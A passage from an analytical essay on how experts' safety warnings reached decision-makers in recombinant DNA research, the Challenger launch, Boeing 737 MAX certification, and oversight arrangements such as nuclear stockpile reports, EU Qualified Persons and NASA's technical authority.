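The method soon became much easier. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked when other laboratories began asking for materials to do the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up. In April 1974 he and a few colleagues met for a day in Massachusetts, and in July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), named two kinds of experiment to defer: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The signatories admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause,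 according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people came, nearly all of them molecular biologists. The result was Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). Its main principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment:

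| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
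| High | Making the most virulent human germs resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too high for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | Do not do the experiment |

Biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria, was the conference's most original contribution, and only people who knew the organisms well could have designed it. One group of specialists worked through the second night to refine it, and by morning they had a plan for a safer virus to carry genes.

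The participants knew much less about what would happen if an organism escaped. The statement says that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and that molecular biologists do not generally study the question. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal epidemics, asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that cause epidemics. By Fredrickson's account, they admitted rather sheepishly that they had too little. So the people who had built the technology were not the best judges of one of its main risks, much as the physicists at Los Alamos had known little about radiation sickness.

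On the last morning Berg called for a vote on a statement the organisers had written overnight. Only four or five people opposed it. Two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. The next day an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

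The permanent rules took another 16 months. When the committee finished its draft in December 1975, Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing, which dismayed the committee's chairman, according to *The End of the Beginning*. NIH released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976 and pointed out that they were stricter than the Asilomar statement (NIH, 1976). But in *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft assessment of the guidelines' environmental impact, NIH conceded that confidence in them "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists."

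### Who had asked the public?

Some scientists had already objected to this arrangement. During the Asilomar conference, an activist group called Science for the People circulated an open letter in which molecular biologists and others doubted that the molecular biology profession could regulate the work wisely on its own. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH would be regulating research it also paid for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

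Berg had chosen the guests, and the organisers had limited the agenda. One of the few non-scientists present later brought many of the leaders back to Asilomar, together with ethicists, historians and officials. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) recounts that this group agreed the original meeting had succeeded only because its organisers had kept to questions of safety. Experts probably could not have agreed in four days on whether anyone should alter human genes. Leaving such questions out made agreement possible, but it also meant that the scientists had decided which questions counted.

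In the scientists' defense, nobody else was in a position to act so early. No official had asked Berg to stop in 1971, and few officials could have understood what he was planning. The first warnings came from a student's conversations, a colleague's phone call and a scientific meeting in 1973. The episode is good evidence that people close to a technology sometimes restrain it against their own interests. But this defense justifies the emergency pause better than the later rules, since by 1975 there was time to consult other people.

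Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, soon demanded to be consulted. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the riskier experiments, and a committee of Harvard scientists had agreed that it would be safe. An associate dean said there was no reason to think the work "ultra-dangerous", but admitted, "It's never been done, so we don't know its consequences" (*Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab*). The city council held hearings on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines, and on 7 July. It then voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments (Science for the People, *Current Opinion*).

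The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. City of Cambridge (1976), his letter to the council, explains why he excluded researchers in the field. Scientists disagreed about the hazards, so he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He also rejected a mix of supporters and opponents, because they would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose residents instead, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The board could hire scientific consultants and request reports from the universities.

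It worked like a jury, according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. They unanimously found that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council passed the stricter rules by nine votes to none in February 1977.

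Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added rules that the scientists had not. It covered every laboratory in the city, whereas the original federal guidelines bound only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Each institution's safety committee had to include a community representative, and a city committee had to give laboratory staff a way to report violations. Violators could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

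The residents therefore reached almost the same technical conclusions as the experts, after a few months' delay. This is weak evidence that the experts were right, because most of what the board knew came from scientists and, according to Cambridge Day, those in favour had the more polished argument. It is better evidence that non-specialists can decide a technical question sensibly if they have time and can question people on both sides. NIH had a similar experience. Fredrickson was reluctant to add lay members to its advisory committee in 1978, but later decided that they had eased the political tension.

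Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation protected scientists' freedom for a while but eventually produced distrust. The change in the council's vote from 5–4 to 9–0 fits that argument, though the federal guidelines and the extra rules may have reassured councillors as much as the board did. Some of the scientists drew the opposite lesson. The magazine *Distillations* quotes Watson calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and Berg describing the politics that followed as "nightmarish and disastrous".

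### Why the biologists had more influence

The law gave the physicists an advisory role with direct access to the commission, and their report reached the president, but they could not stop the bomb because Teller and others were willing to build it. The biologists had no legal authority in 1974, but the experiments could not happen without them, and every laboratory complied. NIH, which paid for much of the research, then enforced their rules. In both cases, authority depended more on control over the work and the money than on a formal right to be heard.

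The drawbacks of waiting were also very different. The pause delayed some experiments by about seven months, and no country would have gained a decisive advantage by ignoring it. Giving up the hydrogen bomb might have left the Soviet Union as the only country that had one. The majority annex had said it was far from certain that the Soviets would produce one within a decade, but they tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955. Nobody knows whether they would have held back if Truman had followed the committee's advice, so nobody can say whether overruling the scientists was a mistake.

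The outcome of the biologists' decision is just as hard to judge. No recombinant DNA laboratory caused an epidemic, and NIH relaxed its rules from January 1979. The precautions may have prevented an accident, or the risk may have been tiny from the start. Both cases are well known because scientists objected publicly or left a long record of their objections. Two such cases cannot show how often experts raise an alarm, how often they are right, or whether a different division of authority would have worked better.

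The biologists also had less money at stake than the builders of a commercial product, though this was changing. The Asilomar statement said the new techniques had no practical application yet, but Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Herbert Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause that both men had called for. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to make medicines with the method. The federal guidelines came out two months later and did not apply to research that companies funded themselves.

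## Accident inquiries: Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

The biologists of 1974 could stop an experiment by not doing it. Engineers in a large company rarely have that power, because someone else decides whether to sell or launch what they have built. Official inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 traced what engineers knew beforehand and who else learned of it.

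### The seals and the cold

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters from stacked segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) compare the design to a tall cup made by stacking several cups with their bottoms cut out. Roger Boisjoly, a co-author, was one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch.

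The rings had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition, and cold made the rubber stiff. In early 1985 Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson squeezed a ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

Two flights suggested that the seals leaked more in the cold. The engineers calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C) during the January 1985 launch, the coldest until then. Gas had blown past the primary ring in two joints and left the grease black. In October 1985, with the rings at 75°F, gas got past again but left less soot, which was light grey. But the seals had held in four test firings on the ground with the rings between 47°F and 50°F.

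### The conference of 27 January

NASA approved each launch through four levels of review. Contractors certified their own hardware in writing, and project managers at NASA's centres checked it. The project managers for the boosters were Lawrence Mulloy and his superior Stanley Reinartz, of the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The next two levels were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, head of space flight at headquarters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, worked out what each of these managers had heard.

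On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. In a first telephone conference at 5.45 pm, the company suggested waiting until at least noon the next day. Reinartz's deputy took this as advice to delay and told him to warn Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to warn Aldrich.

Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a second call at 8.45 pm. Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the seals. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, but that conditions were moving "away from goodness". Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported him.

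The managers at Marshall objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease, but each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

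Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the backup would seal if the primary ring did not. At about 11 pm Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Hardy's remark had given Thiokol something close to a veto, since Marshall would probably have called off the launch if the company had kept objecting. But the company's managers held that veto and only consulted the engineers. Boisjoly accepted this arrangement, telling the commission that managers had a right to hear an engineer and then decide.

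At about 11.30 pm, soon after the call ended, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the area where ships were to recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that the issue had been settled at his level and that nobody had broken a launch rule. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard at 5 am that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it, but he was outside the chain of command for launches and told nobody above him. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

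Moore and Aldrich also did not know that Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of damage to the seals, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. Headquarters did know that the seals had problems, because Thiokol had briefed it in August 1985. The commission thought the senior officials would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known everything. Several of them said the same after the accident, though hindsight may have influenced their answers.

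### Who had to prove what

A contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol could not do.

Nobody could have proved whether the seals would hold, because no shuttle had flown with its seals anywhere near as cold as the forecast. The decision therefore depended heavily on which side had the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence left a 5% chance of losing the shuttle. NASA would postpone if the contractor had to show that the risk was below 1%, but it would launch on the same evidence if an objector had to show that failure was likely. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints did not fail that morning. Cold therefore did not always make joints fail, and the most an engineer could honestly have shown was that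 it raised the risk.

Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. According to Robison and colleagues, one Thiokol engineer said the call was very much like an ordinary readiness review. Hardy said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk for a few hours of schedule. Robison and colleagues reply that the boosters were certified only down to 40°F, so anyone who called them ready for a colder launch seems to have assumed success unless someone proved otherwise. Their argument is persuasive, although Mulloy read the 40°F limit as applying to the fuel, which stays warm much longer than the seals.

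The same thing happened with ice the next morning. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that the launch was safe, because nobody knew where ice from the launch tower would go. The president of its shuttle division believed the company had objected, but NASA's managers took its statement as a caution. The commission found the recommendation ambiguous. A rule requiring each contractor to answer "go" or "no-go" would have been easy to adopt and would have removed the doubt.

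### One bad night or years of acceptance

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the familiar account, in which company executives and Marshall's managers rejected the engineers' calls for a delay. The commission similarly concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

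The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). People notice something their design did not allow for, explain it, fly again without harm, and gradually come to treat it as normal. In her account, the managers were following rules and habits of judgement that had built up over years, not knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule.

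The commission's history of the joint supports her. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Marshall engineers called the design unacceptable as early as 1977. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, both organisations raised the amount of damage they would accept as it recurred, and management never recommended a redesign or called for grounding the shuttle. In 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring could not be relied on once the joint had flexed under pressure, but flights continued. Aldrich testified that the booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so reports of it never entered the system that would have brought them to his office.

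The engineers had also adapted. Boisjoly said bench tests of the first moments after ignition had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. He had warned in writing in July 1985 that a failure could kill the crew, so he was not complacent. But he and his colleagues had become used to working under a decision to keep flying while Thiokol redesigned the joint. Volunteers in the near-miss experiments similarly grew more willing to take risks after lucky escapes.

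Vaughan's account explains well why a burnt seal no longer stopped a launch by 1986. It explains the evening before the launch less well, because the engineers objected that this launch was colder than anything they had learned to accept. The two accounts also point to different remedies. If the engineers had held a veto, they would almost certainly have used it on 27 January, but probably not on most of the flights of 1985, when the joint was already dangerous. For those flights, NASA needed someone from outside the programme to ask why damage that the design did not allow was acceptable. It changed how it approved such exceptions only after losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

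### The chart nobody drew

Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display, put part of the blame on the engineers. He argued in *Visual Explanations* that they had the right theory but failed to show the evidence for it. They sent 13 charts to the conference, none of which plotted damage against temperature for every flight. The charts gave ring temperatures for only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Gas had got past a ring on both, so someone on the call could object that temperature made no difference.

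The flights without seal damage would have made the case much stronger. The commission printed one plot of the flights with damaged seals and another of all the flights. In the first, the flights are spread from 53°F to 75°F in no obvious pattern. The second shows a clear pattern, with damage on all four launches below 65°F but on only three of the 20 or so warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest would have been below half of one per cent. Tufte thought nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a chart like the second.

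Robison and colleagues answer that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at earlier launches, but nobody supplied them. Air temperature was also a poor guide to the temperature of the rings. In January 1985, the air had warmed to 64°F by launch, but the rings were still at 53°F after several freezing days. They also say Tufte plotted the wrong thing, because he scored all kinds of damage together, while the engineers were most afraid of gas getting past a ring that had not sealed.

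Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his reply is convincing about what he could have done in one afternoon. It does less to excuse Thiokol and NASA, which had a year after the cold launch of January 1985 to collect the temperatures. A chart probably would not have settled the matter anyway, because Mulloy had his own evidence, including two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Still, the missing temperatures qualify the usual story, because the engineers knew enough to be alarmed but did not have on hand the figures that would have helped them persuade others.

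### How MCAS grew

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor on the fuselage showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots. It did so by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

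The first version worked only at high speed. It needed two signals, a steep angle and unusually strong acceleration, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The new version worked at low speed, needed only the angle signal, and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. One faulty sensor could now make the system push the nose down repeatedly shortly after take-off.

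*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) traced what happened to knowledge of the system. The regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Date | What happened | Who did not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic | The FAA, whose guidelines assume a response within four seconds |
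| June 2013 | Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because a "new function" might require more certification work and pilot training | Apparently the FAA |
| March 2016 | Two senior managers approved the more powerful version | The FAA officials responsible for the pilots' manual |
| Hours later | Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed | The pilots |

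The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the last two steps. It also found that even inside Boeing, the chief project engineer did not fully understand MCAS, though he was one of the two managers who approved the redesign.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The same aircraft had almost crashed the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit realised that the crew should cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not this remedy, so the next crew never learned of it. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

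### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA leaves much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer. It allows selected Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to check designs against federal rules on its behalf. This is reasonable because a regulator would struggle to hire enough people who know a new aircraft as well as its builders do. In the formal models' terms, the FAA delegates to a well-informed expert with a known bias. But the company whose designs these experts judge also decides their pay and promotion.

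The House Committee documented four occasions in the MAX programme when representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest. One agreed in 2013 to play down MCAS. Another asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could make the system activate wrongly, as happened in both crashes. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about the system activating repeatedly, but Boeing did not properly address them and the representative did not tell the FAA. Not all of this broke the rules, since Boeing was not required to report the test pilot's slow response. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with regulations.

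Boeing had evidence of the conflict at the time. In November 2016 it surveyed its authorised representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to answer, or more afraid to, so the shares among all representatives could be lower or higher. The survey also covered pressure in general, so it does not show that 39% had approved something they thought unsafe. But even if only half that percentage of all representatives felt pressured, the FAA could not safely treat a representative's silence as approval.

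Returning decisions to the regulator would not have been enough. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for instance over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns.

The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, promised legislation when the report came out, according to Raw Story's *US House probe of 737 MAX finds 'disturbing pattern' of Boeing failures* (2020). That December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and report later changes to them. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval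 of a critical design feature. It also approves each new representative individually. Representatives may speak to FAA staff directly, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can be fined.

Congress therefore kept delegation but tried to reduce the bias it caused. The disclosure rules probably matter most, because a representative who is free to speak still can't raise concerns about a redesign he hasn't been told about.

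### Overruled in one case, scattered in the other

The people at Thiokol who understood the danger were all on one call, and they told the managers what they feared. The managers understood the argument and rejected it. More testing or better documents might have helped, but the quickest remedy would have been a rule sending every engineering recommendation against launch to the top level, even if a manager later withdrew it. Aldrich and Moore would then have heard about the 53°F limit. Giving the engineers a veto would also have worked.

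At Boeing, by contrast, probably nobody knew all the relevant facts before the first crash. Different people knew about the test pilot's reaction time, the doubts about the sensor, the stronger software and the shortened manual, and some of them had commercial reasons not to share what they knew. A veto for the authorised representatives would have done little good in 2013, when one of them agreed with the plan to play down MCAS. In 2016 it might have helped the representative who was worried about the sensor. But for anyone to see how dangerous the system had become, someone had to be responsible for comparing each change with what the company had told the regulator and the pilots.

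The contrast is not perfect. Marshall's managers also kept information from their superiors, and the temperature records the engineers lacked were scattered too. At Boeing, managers overruled some warnings that reached them. In 2013 they rejected an engineer's proposal for an additional airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training for pilots.

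### The flights that nobody investigates

Inquiries depend on what witnesses choose to reveal after a disaster. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior manager at the launch site, had argued for a delay, and he was the one who told the commission about the conference, according to the Online Ethics Center. He testified that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied it. A different weakness of the House report is that staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, although they drew on some 600,000 pages of records.

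A more serious problem is that inquiries start from disasters. The six flights that Mulloy allowed by waiving the constraint all came back safely, and nobody would have held hearings about those waivers if Challenger had too. Rockwell warned about ice before the Challenger launch, but the ice played no part in the accident. Ed Pierson, a manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the company in mid-2018 to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. He later wrote twice to the board and received no reply. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash, although his warnings seem to have predicted them.

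Suppose that 20 of 1,000 launches are unsafe and that engineers object to 18 of them. If they also object to 200 of the safe launches, only 8% of their objections are right. If they object to just 10 of the safe ones, 64% are right. An inquiry into the disasters would find the same 18 ignored warnings in both cases. Even in the first case, stopping for every objection would mean about 11 needless delays for each disaster avoided. That would be well worth it for a shuttle with seven people aboard, if each delay lasted only a few days, but not for a product whose worst failure is a nuisance.

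## Rules in other fields that tie approval to technical knowledge

Some fields have standing rules that bring technical knowledge into every approval, including routine ones, whereas accident inquiries propose remedies for one failure at a time. In the United States, the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories report to the president every year. In the European Union, a named specialist must certify each batch of medicine. NASA employs engineers who do not report to project managers. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, can demand a formal review of a decision they think is wrong.

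| Arrangement | Who holds the knowledge | What that person can do | Who can overrule | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear stockpile assessment | Directors of three weapons laboratories | Report to the president in words that nobody may change | The president, who makes the decision | Classified reports, which also go to Congress |
| Qualified Person | A trained specialist working for the manufacturer | Refuse the certificate that a batch needs before sale | No manager, though the company could ask another Qualified Person | A signed register, kept for at least five years |
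| NASA technical authority | Engineers, safety staff and doctors outside the project | Refuse to agree to a risk, and appeal | Higher managers, up to NASA's administrator | A written account of the disagreement |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Any employee | Demand a panel review and a written decision | A senior manager, then the agency's top staff official on appeal | The panel's report and the decision, often public |

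### Reports that nobody may edit

The United States last conducted an explosive nuclear test in 1992. Since then the laboratories have had to judge from inspections, experiments and computer models whether ageing warheads would still work. Congress began requiring an annual report on those judgements in December 2002, according to the legislative notes on CustomsMobile. The rule stood in 50 U.S.C. 2525 until 2025, when Congress moved it to 10 U.S.C. 6117. The current text is in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress Regarding the Condition*.

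The directors of the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, must each assess the weapon types they are responsible for. Each laboratory must also have a "red team", including experts from the other two, to challenge its conclusions. The government may set up another team from the rival design laboratory, with access to all the old test data, to do its own calculations and experiments. Each laboratory director's report must summarise these reviewers' findings.

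The reports are due by 1 December. By 1 February the Secretaries of Energy and Defense must give them to the president "without change", though they can add comments and conclusions of their own. The president has until 15 March to send everything to Congress. If he doesn't, the officials who wrote the reports must brief the defence committees by 30 March. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* also describes the letters as reaching the president unaltered.

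Under a rule like this, General Marshall would have received the Manhattan Project's radiation warnings intact, if the project's chief doctor had been one of the protected authors. Each author must also report anything that makes it harder to judge the weapons accurately, so the president is told about gaps in testing.

The protection begins only with the director, though. A junior physicist who disagrees with the director depends on the director or a red team to report the disagreement. Directors also have their own interests. Reporting doubts about the laboratory's tools may bring in money for better ones, while reporting doubts about a warhead the laboratory designed may reflect badly on it. Directors also have no veto, and nobody has to answer them.

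It is hard to tell how well the system works, because every report is classified. For decades the publicly reported conclusion was that no explosive test was necessary. Directors might have reached that conclusion because the weapons were sound, or because they were reluctant to report that they were not. In a public 2001 audit of the work behind the letters, the Energy Department's inspector general found that the laboratories were often late in investigating defects. Even an unedited letter does not help much if the director who wrote it is still waiting for results. Directors must now list every significant investigation they opened or worked on during the year, so that readers can see what remains unsettled.

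### One signature for each batch

European law has required a Qualified Person at every medicine manufacturer since 1975, and Directive 2001/83/EC sets out the job. A Qualified Person usually needs a university degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and two years' practical experience of testing medicines. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and the product's marketing authorisation (the regulator's permission to sell that medicine). Inspectors can read the register, and national authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties.

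The Qualified Person can veto a batch, but decides only whether it is what the regulator approved. The regulator has already decided whether the medicine's benefits justify its risks. Because nobody can do all the checking alone, European guidance lets the Qualified Person rely on colleagues' tests and audits, provided that the company's quality system justifies it. The guidance also leaves some room for judgement when something unexpected happens during manufacture. The Qualified Person may still certify the batch after an investigation, as long as it meets the registered specifications.

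A Qualified Person's signature does not protect patients from a contaminant that the standard tests don't cover. In 2018, regulators found NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, in valsartan, a blood pressure drug whose active ingredient came from the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai, and a large recall followed. The company had changed its manufacturing process in 2012, but the specification did not include a test for NDMA, so Qualified Persons had been certifying contaminated batches for years, probably in good faith. More courage or independence would not have helped them detect the problem.

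The Qualified Person also depends on the company for a salary. Personal responsibility is meant to offset that, since a Qualified Person who signs carelessly can lose the right to practise. Counting refusals would not show whether it does, because managers who expect a refusal may fix or destroy a bad batch before anyone asks for a signature. A strong Qualified Person might therefore refuse as rarely as a weak one.

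### Engineers outside the project

NASA's version grew out of the loss of the shuttle Columbia. A piece of foam struck its left wing during launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers wanted images of the wing taken in orbit, but managers did not pursue them, and Columbia broke apart while returning on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers did in 1986.

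The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The aim was to prevent the kind of gradual lowering of standards that had led Marshall's managers to accept burnt seals before Challenger.

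NASA settled on a somewhat weaker arrangement, with separate lines of authority for engineering, safety, and health. A project manager still accepts risks for the project, but must first get the relevant technical authorities to agree. An authority who refuses, or anyone else on the project with a serious objection, can use a procedure called formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts, their positions and their recommendations, in one document if possible, and take the dispute to the next level of management. The dissenter can keep appealing as far as the administrator. Someone who disagrees can also have the objection noted and support the decision anyway, which reserves formal dissent for disputes that people think are worth pursuing.

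### What happened on Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule strained this arrangement. In June 2024 it took the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could not move forward until the crew and ground teams recovered four of them. After about two months of tests and argument, NASA brought Starliner home without its crew. The astronauts returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule.

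Two official reviews gave very different accounts of those two months. The first came from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and Congress on safety. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised the decision as the product of a strong safety culture. The panel judged that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice", that senior leaders were closely involved, and that NASA had demanded proof that a return on Starliner was safe.

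The second was a 312-page investigation that NASA published in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that the investigation's section on the organisation drew on 66 interviews with people from senior managers to line engineers. Some felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe. They thought strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme, which buys flights from private companies, were lobbying for Starliner. One compared voicing an opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill". NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who was not in charge during the flight, blamed too little involvement by senior leaders.

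The panel and the investigators probably contradict each other partly because they heard from different people. Panel members attended formal reviews and spoke mostly to leaders, while the investigators also heard from people who had to pass their objections up to leaders. The panel also knew that the decision had turned out well, and took a further thruster failure on the empty capsule's return as confirmation that it was wise. What NASA's managers knew beforehand is a better test. People who remember an ugly argument may exaggerate in interviews how one-sided it was, but several interviewees brought up the behaviour in meetings without being asked, which makes the problem hard to dismiss.

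Those who urged caution won the argument over the crew's return, but conditions were unusually favourable to them. Another capsule was available and, as the panel noted, the flight had already met the objectives that needed a crew on board. Technical objections seem to have counted for less before the launch, when caution would have meant another delay. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before 2019 had shown that they might overheat. The investigators found that NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem.

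NASA had also waived a requirement for backup thrusters in the crew module. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could not work out how NASA had justified the waiver, since there were apparently no suitable flight or test data to support it. When one of the module's thrusters failed on the way home, the capsule had only one left for that direction of control, and losing it would have killed any crew aboard. The Columbia board had wanted one independent body to control every waiver, with cases like this in mind.

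Separate management could not make up for NASA's lack of information. According to Aerospace America, the investigators concluded that NASA's "limited touch" style of contracting had left it without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently. The Reuters journalist Joey Roulette quotes their finding that officials were reluctant to challenge Boeing's interpretations, partly because they feared the company would leave the programme. NASA had formal authority over the flight, but Boeing held much of the real authority. NASA wanted two companies able to carry its astronauts, and Isaacman admitted in NASA's announcement that this goal had influenced engineering decisions.

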